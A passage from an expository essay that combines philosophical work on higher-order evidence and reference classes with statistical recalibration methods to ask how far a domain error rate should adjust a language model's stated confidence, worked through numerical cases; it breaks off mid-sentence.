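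Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz defend this evidence-based version, which they call Evidential Calibration, in *Respecting All The Evidence* (2015). They think rational belief should reflect both first-order and higher-order evidence, and that giving up either would be an unnecessary loss. An advantage of their version is that misreading the evidence is still a failure of rationality, however good the person's record.

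A user who wants to know whether the model's "yes" is right needs a number for that "yes", even if the model's own information best supports "no". So a confidence signal has to follow the judgment-based version. A form of Schoenfield's complaint then applies, because a model could satisfy that version by attaching 0.66 to every medical answer. This would make the signal less useful, but the 0.66 would still be right on average. And because the number comes from counted errors, a model can't get a high one just by rating its own answers highly.

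Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* (2023) sets out the difficulties of traditional calibrationism and defends a new version called Evidence-Discounting. It also distinguishes between evidence that someone reasons badly and evidence that she is unreliable. Ye's example is a doctor who learns that a drug has made her miss crucial symptoms. The doctor may analyse the symptoms she has noticed perfectly well, but her diagnoses will still often be wrong. Medical error rates include both kinds of failure, since a model can reason badly from good information or well from outdated text. A user who only wants to know how likely an answer is to be right doesn't need to know how much each kind contributes.

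### Which reliability?

Calibrationists hold that confidence should match reliability, but the model's reliability can be measured in more than one way. It gets 66% of all medical questions right. Among those it answers with 0.9 confidence, it gets 90% right in case A and 82% in case B.

If reliability means accuracy on medical answers given with 0.9 confidence, calibrationism gives the right number in both cases and agrees with the screening-off condition. If it means accuracy over all of medicine, calibrationism replaces the signal with 0.66, which did worst in the Brier comparison because it discards the accurate information in the signal.

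Philosophers may have had little reason to separate these two figures because the two are equal in the field's favourite example. Hypoxic pilots feel clear-headed whether or not they have calculated correctly. If all of them feel sure, their success rate when they feel sure is the same 50% as their overall success rate. The definitions also hide the difference. For Schoenfield, a judgment is the proposition that someone would regard as most likely on the first-order evidence alone, so it reflects which way she leans but not how strongly. White's rule likewise applies to anyone who "draws a conclusion", whether she found the matter obvious or could barely decide.

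Calibrationism does not require using the broader, domain-wide figure. Schoenfield defines expected reliability as the probability it is rational to assign to one's judgment being correct. Elga's version, which concerns disagreement between advisers, makes that probability conditional on whatever one has learned about the circumstances. If those circumstances include the model's confidence signal, the relevant probability is the one for answers given at 0.9 confidence.

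The best argument for using 0.66 is that nobody may have checked the model's confidence signal. If evaluators know that the model gets 34% of medical questions wrong but have never counted how often its 0.9 answers are right, 0.66 is the only measured figure they have. The signal then deserves no more trust than a pilot's feeling of clear-headedness. This is a good reason to distrust the signal, but only until someone has done the count.

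Another objection is that a model's accuracy on medical answers given with 0.9 confidence is an average, and its accuracy on drug interactions may differ. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which class to use the generality problem. For a user, the best class is the narrowest one with enough answers to measure. The encyclopedia suggests that calibrationists might solve the problem by working out how much a person must set aside when she assesses herself.

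### What a judge must set aside

Schoenfield imagines a stubborn pilot who accepts calibrationism but still refuses to change her mind. The pilot agrees that people in her condition are right only half the time. But she has done the calculation, so she reasons that there is enough fuel. Since that is also what she concluded, she infers that this must be one of the times she got it right.

Christensen and others rule this out with a principle called Independence. In Schoenfield's formulation, a person's estimate of her own reliability must be independent of the reasoning in question. The pilot may consider her altitude and the record of other pilots, but she may not use her fuel calculation to show that the calculation was sound. Ye compares evidence to a knife. Someone who learns that her hands will shake uncontrollably shouldn't use even a perfectly good knife, and someone who learns that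 she can't use a body of evidence properly shouldn't use it, even if it is good evidence.

There is a case for counting a model's confidence signal as part of the reasoning that Independence sets aside, since the signal comes from the same computation as the answer. If the signal is a token probability, the model used that same number to pick its words. If the model confused the two drugs, that error may also have raised its confidence. A user who lets the 0.9 outweigh the 34% could therefore seem to repeat the stubborn pilot's mistake by relying on the model's own assessment of its answer.

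The comparison with the pilot fails if the user relies on the signal's track record. The pilot has to assume that there is enough fuel, which is the point at issue. The user reasons that medical answers with this signal have been right 90% of the time, that this answer has the signal, and that it is therefore 90% likely to be right. None of these premises is about the two drugs, so someone who knew no pharmacology and hadn't read the answer could reason the same way. The signal can therefore serve as an instrument reading even if it comes from the suspect reasoning, provided that the evidence for trusting it comes from elsewhere.

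Elga's list of permitted circumstances supports this. According to the encyclopedia, it includes how much coffee each person has had, whether the reasoning invites a type of mistake that one of them is prone to, and how absurd the other person's answer seems. Elga lets that last item count even though it is a product of one's own judgment. Critics of Independence, including Thomas Kelly, have similarly argued that quite specific facts about someone's reasoning are often highly relevant to whether she is right. Christensen has replied to these critics, and his later work examines how a single piece of evidence can have several effects, only some of which a person should set aside. On that approach, a person can use "the model produced a signal of 0.9" as a premise, but not "the model reasoned that the drugs don't interact."

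This defence works only if the record comes from the same signal under the same conditions. If a new prompt or an update to the model has changed how often answers scored 0.9 are correct, the old counts no longer support a new reading of 0.9. This is a practical worry because Kim and Kang found that token scores depend heavily on the text before the answer.

Treating one's own reasoning as an instrument also causes problems in the philosophers' cases, as *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explains. Suppose a pilot treats her reasoning as an instrument that reports what her gauges support, and learns that it does no better than chance. The formula then returns her to her starting credence about what they support. She ends up undecided about the fuel only if that starting credence is ½. But then the gauges should leave her undecided about the fuel even before she reasons, although the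 example stipulated that they strongly support one conclusion. If she gives up the stipulation and holds that the gauges support a conclusion only in combination with her instrument's reading, then she believes that the reading "the gauges alone support this" is false.

A confidence signal avoids this problem because it can be read as an indicator of whether the answer is correct, rather than as a report on what the evidence supports or what it is rational to believe, and it can be tested against right and wrong answers. Schoenfield's own proposal moves in a similar direction. She separates a person's instant reactions from the opinions the person would reach on reflection, and has the person revise the reactions in light of those opinions, as if they came from an expert whose reliability can change. The case of a user and a model's signal is simpler because the two are already separate.

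### Total evidence and counting twice

Kelly objects to Independence because it seems irrational to ignore evidence. He argues that if higher-order evidence overrides everything that came before it, a person can reason badly, adjust to her known reliability, and no longer have her mistakes count against her. Christensen replies that someone who did every step properly is still more rational than someone who made the initial mistake. Kelly himself defends the Total Evidence View, on which rational belief depends on first-order and higher-order evidence together. Schoenfield notes that this view isn't a form of calibrationism, since it might lead the pilot to reduce her confidence but not all the way to 0.5.

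Applying Kelly's view to the drug question means taking all the evidence into account, which doesn't require averaging 0.9 and 0.66. The user's evidence is that the signal is 0.9, that the question is medical, and whatever she knows about how often such answers are right. In case A, her total evidence gives 0.9. She has considered the 34% error rate and found that it makes no difference, much as a detective who already knows that the suspect was at the scene can read the fingerprint report and leave her opinion unchanged.

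In case A, a compromise would count the difficulty of medicine twice, because most of the model's medical answers already get 0.6 on account of that difficulty. Halfway between 0.9 and 0.66 is 0.78, which is too low for answers that are right nine times in ten. In case B, the signal didn't reflect the difficulty, so lowering the 0.9 would count it for the first time. Averaging is still a poor way to do this, because it would raise the confidence of other medical answers from 0.6 to 0.63, although they are right only half the time.

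The signal and the errors both come from one model trained on one body of text, but that doesn't by itself make the 34% redundant. In case B they also come from the same model, and the domain still matters. Double counting means treating two overlapping pieces of evidence as independent. Using the accuracy of answers that share both the signal and the domain avoids this, however much the two overlap.

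In *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, Schwarz offers a helpful explanation of why many people feel that a track record couldn't matter to the question itself. An ideal reasoner who has worked out that 23 times 17 is 391 can't get evidence against it, since there is no possible situation in which it is false. Being told that she has made a mistake therefore gives her no reason to change her mind. But real people lack the time and ability to work out everything their evidence supports, so they should usually become less confident when they get evidence of a mistake. Schwarz thinks that even an ideal reasoner should do so if she doesn't know that she is ideal. He adds that it is hard to work out how this evidence should matter without a good model of imperfect reasoning.

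Language models are imperfect reasoners too. If a signal perfectly reflected everything in the question, like the ideal signal in the previous section, knowing the question's subject would tell us nothing more. An actual signal may miss something, and we can find out how much by counting the errors, without a full theory of imperfect reasoning.

### When evidence of evidence is evidence

The debate about disagreement has produced a theorem with nearly the same condition. Richard Feldman has argued that evidence of evidence is evidence. If a user learns that a trustworthy colleague has good evidence for a claim, she seems to gain evidence for it herself. Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, defines evidence for a claim as anything that raises its probability, and shows that Feldman's principle can fail under this definition.

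His main counterexample comes from Branden Fitelson. Someone draws a card from a standard pack, and John knows which card it is. Learning that the card is black makes it more likely that John knows it is the ace of spades, which is excellent evidence that it is an ace. But it doesn't make the card more likely to be an ace, because the chance is 1 in 13 either way.

Roche's repair is a condition under which support does pass along a chain. Suppose X is evidence for Y, and Y is evidence for Z. Then X is evidence for Z if

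P(Z given Y and X) ≥ P(Z given Y), and
P(Z given not-Y and X) ≥ P(Z given not-Y).

So X must not lower the probability of Z once we know whether Y is true. The card example breaks this condition. If the card isn't the ace of spades, 3 of the remaining 51 cards are aces, but only 1 of the remaining 25 black cards is an ace. Strict screening off, where X makes no difference to that probability, is the special case in which both lines are equalities.

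In case A, a history question is more likely than a medical one to get a signal of 0.9, and an answer at 0.9 is more likely to be right than one at 0.6. Within each confidence level, the chance of a right answer is the same for both subjects. Roche's condition therefore holds, and the subject must be evidence about correctness. The figures confirm this, since 84% of the history answers are right and 66% of the medical ones. A user who can't see the signal should therefore take the subject into account. A user who can see it should not, because the same equalities that satisfy Roche's condition make the subject's error rate redundant once the signal is known.

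The chain is missing in case B, where both subjects get 0.9 equally often and the subject is informative for reasons unrelated to the signal. The chain can also mislead, as it does with the cards. Suppose a model gives high confidence to 700 of 1,000 medical answers and 300 of 1,000 history answers. In medicine, it gets 80% of the high-confidence answers right and 40% of the others. In history, it gets 95% and 75% right. A medical answer is then more likely to get high confidence, and high-confidence answers are right more often overall. Yet 68% of the medical answers are right, compared with 81% of the history answers.

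Eyal Tal and Juan Comesaña raised two objections to Roche's use of screening off and proposed a rival principle based on defeaters, meaning evidence that removes the support other evidence gives. In *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, Roche (2017) answers that the objections fail and that the rival principle has counterexamples. A more practical reservation is that Roche's conclusion depends mostly on the screening-off condition, which someone still has to establish case by case. When Roche applies it to a colleague who is confident that a departmental meeting has moved, he relies on what seems plausible about the colleague. For a language model's confidence signal, evaluators can check the condition by counting right and wrong answers.

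### Correcting oneself by one's own record

Sherrilyn Roush's proposal comes closest to answering the drug question. In *Second Guessing* (2009), she describes a witness who is 0.95 confident that John is the murderer because she saw him do it. Roush asks how confident the witness should be after learning of psychologists' evidence that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident.

Many philosophers have accepted a principle that seems to leave you no room to revise your confidence. It says that, given that your credence in a claim is n, your credence in it should be n. Roush thinks this is right as long as nothing else you believe is relevant, since merely noticing your own confidence is no reason to change it. But the principle is wrong if it applies whatever else you believe, because you may also have beliefs about how reliable you are at that level of confidence.

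Roush's alternative makes the reliability explicit. Suppose someone believes q to degree n, and believes that the objective probability of q, when they believe it to degree n, is z. Their credence in q should then become z. Roush derives this from the widely accepted principle that a person's credence in a claim should match what they take its objective probability to be. The correction can raise or lower their credence, and someone who is already calibrated doesn't need to change it.

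If n is the signal and z is the accuracy at that signal within the domain, Roush's rule gives the procedure needed in cases A and B, including the upward correction for history in case B. Unlike White's rule, it conditions on how confident the person was, so it never assigns the same confidence to everything in a domain.

Christensen has shown that if a person has perfect knowledge of her own credences, the principle Roush rejects follows. Roush accepts the proof but denies that rationality requires such knowledge. She thinks what someone believes is an empirical matter, like how many people have swine flu. This counts against her view for anyone who thinks ideal reasoners know their own minds. The objection doesn't affect a user who corrects a model's signal, because the user can know exactly what the signal is without it being her own credence.

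A more serious difficulty is deciding which past judgments are relevant. Roush writes of one's reliability about "q-like matters", but the drug question is like other medical questions, other drug questions and other yes-or-no questions. She intends z to be the person's best estimate given everything relevant they know about how they made the judgment. That is a sensible standard, but the person must already have the estimate to use her rule.

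The 34% is not such an estimate, since it fits both the 90% accuracy of case A and the 82% of case B. Roush's *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (2017) extends the rule to uncertain evidence about reliability, using Richard Jeffrey's method for updating on uncertain evidence. In effect, the extended rule weights each possible value of z by its probability. A user who thought cases A and B were equally likely and the only possibilities would give the drug answer a 0.86 probability of being correct.

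## How much an error rate should move confidence

A user can often do better than guess between cases A and B, because the model's mean confidence on medical questions differs between them. Anyone who can run the model on the 1,000 test questions can average its confidence over them, without an answer key, and compare the result with the published error rate.

### The confidence gap

The confidence gap is a model's mean confidence in a domain minus its accuracy there. In case A, the gap for medicine is zero. The signal already implied the 34% error rate that the evaluators found, so that figure gives the user no reason to change anything. In case B, the mean confidence of 0.75 implies an error rate of 25%, but the actual rate was 34%. The model's confidence on medical questions should therefore come down by 0.09 on average.

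A high error rate is therefore no reason in itself to lower confidence. A model that gets 60% of its questions about rare diseases wrong, with a mean confidence of 0.4 on them, has no gap between its confidence and its accuracy. If a model gets 5% of spelling questions wrong at a mean confidence of 0.99, the gap is 0.04, and its confidence about spelling should fall.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure, borrowed from psychology, to 11 models. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, the same gap as in case B. But the gap depended heavily on the questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, and all but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading passages. Someone who knew only the average gap would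 lower a model's confidence on a science question when she should raise it. The gap has to be measured in the relevant domain, on the same questions as the error rate.

A gap can also arise by chance. If the signal in case B were calibrated in medicine, the gap over 1,000 questions would typically be within about 0.013 of zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap of 0.09. Over 50 questions, the gap would typically be within about 0.06 of zero, so a gap of 0.09 would be weak evidence of miscalibration.

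Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a signal's miscalibration, measured as the average distance between confidence and accuracy over all confidence levels, is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and mean accuracy. In case B, confidence is 0.08 too high at one level and 0.10 too high at the other, so the average distance is 0.09, the same as the gap. In case C, confidence is 0.2 too high on the 200 answers at 0.9 and 0.05 too low on the 800 at 0.6. These errors cancel, so the gap is zero even though the average distance is 0.08.

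The difference between two domains' error rates, such as 34% in medicine and 16% in history, isn't enough to determine miscalibration. Afrin and Shihab show that miscalibration in the new domain is at least the drop in accuracy, minus the drop in mean confidence, minus any gap between confidence and accuracy in the old domain. In case A, accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.18 lower in medicine than in history, so the minimum miscalibration in medicine is 0. In case B, mean confidence is the same in both domains, but in history it is 0.09 below accuracy, so the minimum is 0.09.

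When a model's confidence is distributed the same way in two domains, the difference in accuracy gives only a minimum for how miscalibrated the model is across them. Suppose that in each domain, the model gives half its answers a confidence of 1 and the other half a confidence of 0. In the first domain, all the answers at 1 are right and all the answers at 0 are wrong. In the second, half the answers at each level are right. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, but confidence matches accuracy exactly at each level in the first and is off by 0.5 at each level in the second.

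Afrin and Shihab also tested the comparison on 13 language models acting as judges, which stated the probability that another model's answer was correct. They fitted a correction to a judge's scores in one of eight domains, from mathematics to summarisation, and applied it in another. The correlation between the correction's performance and the difference in accuracy between the two domains was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. When a second model wrote the answers, the correlation fell to 0.09.

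### What one number can correct

In case B, the user knows the signal is 0.09 too high on average, but not how to divide the reduction between answers at 0.9 and answers at 0.6. The simplest method subtracts 0.09 from both scores. Another multiplies both by 0.66/0.75, or 0.88.

Statisticians often prefer to work with odds. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and 0.6 is odds of 1.5 to 1. The user multiplies all the odds by the one factor that makes the mean confidence equal the accuracy of 0.66. Here that factor is about 0.604, which turns 9 into 5.4 and 1.5 into 0.91, or probabilities of 0.84 and 0.48. This method is known as a log-odds shift because multiplying odds by a factor adds a constant to their logarithms, here about −0.50.

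| Correction to medical answers in case B | 0.9 becomes | 0.6 becomes | Brier score in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.207 |
| Subtract 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.199 |
| Multiply by 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.200 |
| Log-odds shift of −0.50 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.199 |
| Replace with 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.224 |
| True accuracy at each level | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.199 |

Any of the first three corrections achieves nearly all the available improvement. Replacing the signal with 0.66 is still worse than leaving it unchanged. In case A, the replacement changes the confidence of 200 answers by 0.24 and of 800 answers by 0.06, which adds 0.2 × 0.24² + 0.8 × 0.06² = 0.0144 to the Brier score.

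Flat subtraction comes closest to the truth here only because the example has similar errors at both levels. It fails near 0 and 1, where it would turn a confidence of 0.05 into −0.04 and 0.99 into 0.90, a tenfold increase in the chance of error. The log-odds shift turns 0.99 into 0.984. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had the same problem when they added a local correction to each confidence, so they switched to a formula that shrinks the correction as the confidence nears 0 or 1.

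All these methods match the 34%, and so do infinitely many others. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, studies the same problem in banking, where a lender often has an estimate of how many borrowers will default but not of which ones. One extreme solution gives every borrower the average rate, and the other gives some borrowers a probability of 1 and the rest 0, with enough 1s to match that rate. In his worked example, a score has 17 grades and the default rate rises from 1% to 5%. He tried eight methods, and seven of them matched the 5% or came very close. The AUROC implied by their probabilities ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, so they disagreed a great deal about individual borrowers.

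Tasche's remedy is to pick the correction that also preserves the AUROC measured on earlier data. A user could do the same if she knew how well the signal ranks medical answers, but she can't infer this from an error rate. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates confidence for models whose internals are hidden, found AUROCs from 0.616 on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam to 0.995 on LiveBench. Across its benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.045.

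#### Why the log-odds shift is a sensible default

Political campaigns use the log-odds shift to adjust each voter's predicted probability of support. After the election they know each precinct's total but not the individual votes, because the ballot is secret. *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates* (Rosenman and Olivella, 2021) shows that, among all sets of probabilities that add up to the known total, the shift produces the one closest to the original predictions, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions. It also shows that the shift closely approximates the Bayesian update on that total. In simulations with 1,000 voters and totals 20% above or below the prediction, the typical error was under 0.0005.

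This justification applies only to the voters who were counted. If the original probabilities are right and people vote independently, the total in one precinct isn't evidence about how someone in another voted. Likewise, the drug question wasn't among the 1,000 test questions, so the user has to believe that the extra errors come from a lasting fault in the signal on medical questions to apply the shift to it. That belief is reasonable, because the gap is seven times larger than chance would typically produce.

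The shift also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence and treats every kind of answer alike. Rosenman and Olivella point out that it could not have accounted for the Democrats' poor results among Hispanic voters in 2020. For the same reason, it can't account for a model being overconfident about drug interactions but accurate about anatomy. Across 48 model-dataset pairs, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found mostly uniform overconfidence in some, where one shift might be enough, and a mix of overconfidence and underconfidence in others, where it wouldn't be.

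#### A formula that counts the difficulty twice

Another formula looks even more principled and can do real damage. It treats a domain's accuracy as a base rate. The model gets 75% of all questions right and 66% of medical ones, so the user multiplies the odds for every medical answer by

(0.66 / 0.34) / (0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 0.65.

This turns 0.9 into 0.85 and 0.6 into 0.49. Tasche notes that the formula is popular in credit risk, and in case B it comes fairly close to the truth. But it doesn't depend on the confidence gap, so it gives the same answers in case A, where 0.9 and 0.6 were already right. Mean confidence in medicine would fall to 0.56, although the model is right 66% of the time there.

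The formula assumes that right answers get each confidence level as often in medicine as overall, and that wrong answers do too. In case A, 60% of all right answers get a confidence of 0.9, but only 27% of right medical answers do. The model's confidence is already lower to reflect the difficulty of medicine, and the formula lowers it again.

#### Two numbers instead of one

A more flexible correction has a slope as well as a shift:

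corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds.

Here a moves the confidence in every answer in the same direction, and b stretches or compresses the differences between answers. A slope b below 1 means the original confidences were too extreme. In case B, a = −0.34 and b = 0.85 recover the true 0.82 and 0.50. In case C, b is only about 0.13, because answers at 0.9 are hardly more accurate than answers at 0.6. One error rate can't determine both a and b, so a user who knows only the 34% error rate must assume a value for b. The log-odds shift assumes that b is 1.

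That assumption is reasonable in a standard case from medicine. Suppose researchers build a risk model in a country where 10% of patients have some complication, and doctors use it in a country where 20% do. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, explains that the model will underestimate the risk while its slope stays around 1, and recommends refitting in such cases. When the slope is in doubt, statisticians need outcomes for individual patients. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) refits the intercept and slope separately for each group of diagnoses, and an evaluator could do the same for each domain.

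The two-number correction can help language models far more than it helps in the made-up cases. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted it within each of three biomedical domains, using half of the cases to correct the other half. Brier scores fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four untrained models and by at most 0.007 for the three trained ones, compared with 0.008 in case B. These are the most such a correction could achieve, because it needs cases with known answers from the domain itself. It also barely changed the ranking of the answers. *Pinocchio* reports the same limit. About 100 labelled answers from an unfamiliar domain cut its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050 but did not restore the discrimination it had lost there.

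Whoever computed the 34% had to mark 1,000 answers. If they had also recorded the confidence signal for each answer, they could have published accuracy at each confidence level, which would answer the user's question directly.

### Updating when calibration is uncertain

Often nobody has published the gap or the table, and the user has only an opinion about how far to trust the signal. Suppose she is 70% sure that 0.9 means 0.9 in medicine, and otherwise thinks it means 0.7. Her confidence in the drug answer should be

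0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84.

This is Roush's rule for uncertain reliability, with two possible values. It also shows that uncertainty about calibration usually lowers a high confidence, because the true figure has more room to be below 0.9 than above it.

Suppose she then marks 10 medical answers that all had a signal of 0.9 and finds 2 wrong. Bayes' theorem multiplies the weight on each possibility by the probability of the result under that possibility. This particular sequence of right and wrong answers has a probability of 0.9⁸ × 0.1² = 0.0043 if a signal of 0.9 means a 0.9 chance of being right, and 0.7⁸ × 0.3² = 0.0052 if it means a 0.7 chance. The weight on the first possibility falls from 0.70 to 0.66, and her confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.83. The model made errors at twice the rate that 0.9 implies, but ten answers are too few to change her confidence much.

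| Errors among medical answers at 0.9 | Only 0.9 or 0.7 possible | Any accuracy possible |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 in 10 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 10 in 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 22 in 100 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Ten errors in 100 raise her confidence, because she had doubted that the signal was calibrated and this is the result a calibrated signal would produce. In the middle column, any large test moves the figure up towards 0.9 if its error rate is below about 19%, and down towards 0.7 if it is above.

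The last row shows a weakness of allowing only two possible accuracies. The model got 78 of 100 answers right, but the user ends up at 0.70 because her only options are 0.7 and 0.9, and 0.7 fits the record better. The right-hand column avoids this by allowing any accuracy. It treats her initial opinion as a record of 10 earlier answers, 8.4 of them right, and adds the new answers. After 22 errors in 100, this gives (8.4 + 78) / (10 + 100) = 0.79. The choice of 10 is a judgment about how easily evidence should change her opinion, and it matters less as the test grows.

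The 34% error rate is harder to use because it covers medical answers at every confidence level. How much it should change the user's confidence depends on the error rate each possibility predicts. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to 200 medical answers and 0.6 to 800, as in case A, and the user worries that it is generally overconfident, so that its 0.9 answers are right 70% of the time and its 0.6 answers 40% of the time. The model would then get 54% of medical questions wrong. An error rate of 34% practically rules this out, and her confidence in the drug answer should rise from 0.84 to 0.90. If she instead worries that she is in case C, where the 0.9 answers are right 70% of the time and the 0.6 answers 65% of the time, the error rate should leave her confidence at 0.84, because cases A and C both predict 34%.

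### Which class of questions?

The generality problem, of which class to choose, has a counterpart in the philosophy of probability called the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, separates it into a metaphysical problem and an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem, of which class gives an event its true probability, goes away if every probability is conditional on something. Accuracy given that a question is medical and accuracy given that it is medical with a signal of 0.9 are then different quantities that don't conflict. Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains, so the user still has to decide which of the two should guide her.

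The classic answer, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which one has reliable figures. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, illustrates it with Flint, a neighbour's dachshund. Someone who knows what proportion of dogs and what proportion of dachshunds have fleas should use the figure for dachshunds. For the drug question, this favours the figure for medical answers given with 0.9 confidence over the figure for medical answers in general, and the figure for drug interaction answers given with 0.9 confidence over both.

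Reichenbach's rule needs a limit, because the narrowest class contains only this one question, and the model's accuracy there is either 0 or 1, which doesn't help. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed stating every frequency as a range. On his test, the narrow class overrides the broad one unless the broad class's range lies entirely inside the narrow class's range. In Thorn's example, we want the probability that a southern Californian has a degree. If exactly 25% of Californians have one, and we know only that the share among southern Californians is between 10% and 40%, we can use the 25%.

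In case A, the model got 180 of the 200 medical answers it gave with 0.9 confidence right, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 0.85 to 0.94. If 10 of those answers concern drug interactions and 8 are right, the interval for interactions is about 0.44 to 0.97. This contains the whole medical interval, so by Kyburg's test the user should stay at 0.9. If there are 50 interaction answers and 35 are right, the interval is about 0.55 to 0.82. This doesn't overlap the medical interval, so she should use the rate for interactions, 0.7.

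Thorn argues that Kyburg's test lets the broad class win in some cases where it shouldn't. One drawback is that the test ignores the 8 out of 10 in the first example altogether, although that result is slight evidence that interactions are harder. Thorn prefers to reason from expected frequencies, which a user can estimate by combining the two classes. She might count the broad figure of 0.9 as 20 answers, 18 of them right. Eight out of 10 then lowers her estimate to 0.87, and 35 out of 50 lowers it to 0.76. The broad figure should count as more answers if accuracy at 0.9 confidence usually varies little from topic to topic, and as fewer if it varies a lot.

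Experiments have given mixed results on how useful a few labelled answers from a narrow class are. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) chose the slope b for various mixtures of academic subjects, using 20 labelled answers from each mixture. This correction raised the average calibration error of Google's PaLM 2 Large from 0.063 to 0.079, and that of Meta's LLaMA 65B from 0.109 to 0.120. Afrin and Shihab had better results with only 16 labelled answers. Their slope correction had a harm rate of 0.09, against 0.34 for a two-number correction carried over from another domain.

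A likely reason for the difference is the quality of the signals before correction. Li and colleagues started from signals that were already fairly good, while Afrin and Shihab's judges had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 one gets by always saying 0.5. A noisy correction can improve a very bad signal but make a decent one worse. Afrin and Shihab also compared against a correction from the wrong domain, which is easy to beat.

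Li and colleagues did better by training a second model on other subjects. From 20 questions without their answers, it predicts how accurate the first model will be at each confidence level on similar questions. This cut the calibration error to 0.053 for PaLM 2 Large and 0.074 for LLaMA 65B. The method works only if new subjects resemble the old ones. Afrin and Shihab prove that without some such assumption, no method that uses only ungraded answers from a new domain can guarantee calibration there.

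Sometimes neither class is narrower than the other. Thorn gives the example of a person who knows that 60% of small dogs and 40% of boarhounds live for twelve years, and that Flint is both, but knows nothing about dogs that are both. Reichenbach would have her form no judgment about Flint. Thorn thinks it is reasonable to conclude that the probability is from 0.4 to 0.6. For an answer that is both medical and yes-or-no, the range between the two classes' accuracies is likewise a sensible default, but the true accuracy can be outside it. For example, answers given with 0.9 confidence can be 90% accurate in each of two overlapping classes and 80% accurate where they overlap.

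### Selected tests and outdated figures

Thorn also describes a deliberately misleading class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before the age of twelve. Almost none of its members reach twelve, but only because of how someone chose them. Tests of language models can have a milder form of the same fault. Test builders often want hard questions, and the effect on the confidence gap depends on how they find those questions.

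If test makers choose hard topics and the model's confidence falls on those topics, no gap appears between confidence and accuracy. A test of only the 800 medical questions at 0.6 in case A would have an error rate of 40% and a mean confidence of 0.6. But suppose the test makers start with all the medical questions in case A and, to make the test harder, keep every question the model got wrong and only half of those it got right. At 0.9, this leaves 90 right answers and 20 wrong ones. At 0.6, it leaves 240 right and 320 wrong. The error rate is now 51% and mean confidence is 0.65, a gap of about 0.16, even though the model is still perfectly calibrated on ordinary medical questions.

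This kind of selection halves the odds of a right answer at every confidence level, which is a log-odds shift of −0.69. Users should apply that shift only if their question comes from the same selection. Anyone who knows how the test makers chose the questions can reverse the shift by doubling the odds. If the test makers filtered the questions with a different model, the size of the distortion depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap, and nobody can reverse it without measuring that overlap.

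Sometimes a test's design completely determines the accuracy measured on it. In one of Michael and colleagues' test sets, models rated the correctness of answers that someone else had written, about half of which were deliberately false. Accuracy was about 52% for every model, regardless of what the model knew.

The error rate also depends on the form of the question. Suppose a language model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random. If it gets 34% wrong on questions with four options, it must be guessing on about 45% of them, since a quarter of its guesses are right. With the same knowledge, it would get about 23% wrong on yes-or-no questions, and about 45% wrong if it had to write out the answers and never guessed correctly. These figures are only illustrative, because real models can rule out some options. Still, many medical tests are multiple choice and the drug question is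 yes-or-no, so a model's error rate on those tests may not apply directly to it.

An error rate may also come from an earlier version of the model. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were consistently overconfident on clinical questions, while the newer GPT-5 was slightly underconfident. A user who lowered GPT-5's confidence to correct for GPT-4o's overconfidence would move it in the wrong direction. Better accuracy also doesn't guarantee less overconfidence. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that larger models tended to answer questions about medical images more accurately, but the overconfidence gap stayed high at every size.

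An old record can still be useful if the user discounts it. Suppose the 22 errors in 100 came from the previous version, and she counts ten old answers as one new one. She then adds 7.8 right answers out of 10 to her initial opinion and arrives at 0.81 instead of 0.79. But if the old test questions and answer key are available, evaluators can run the new version on them and record its signal along with its mistakes. This gives a new error rate, gap and table without new marking by experts, provided the questions aren't in the new model's training data.

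## How a domain's difficulty enters the confidence signal, and how it fails to

All the corrections so far apply the 34% after the model has produced its confidence signal. A well-trained signal may not need them. A question's wording shows its subject, so a predictor can learn to be less confident on subjects where its answers are often wrong.

### Why training rewards using the subject

Suppose engineers train a predictor to estimate the probability that each answer is right, and score it with a proper loss. A proper loss is a penalty that is lowest on average when the predictor gives the true probability. Examples are the Brier score and the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. In case B, medical answers given 0.9 are right 82% of the time and have an average logarithmic loss of 0.50. Giving them 0.82 instead would lower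 that loss to 0.47. Training therefore pushes the predictor to use the subject, along with any other feature it can detect that separates easier questions from harder ones.

The theorem by Liu and colleagues, which limits a score's miscalibration within groups when its excess error is small, turns this tendency into a guarantee. It assumes that the loss is at least some multiple κ of the squared error, and that it belongs to a family called Bregman divergences, for which the true probability is the best forecast. It also assumes that the average loss is flat at the ideal score, which uses both the features and the group. Squared error satisfies all this with κ = 1, and the logarithmic loss qualifies too. In its general form, the bound is

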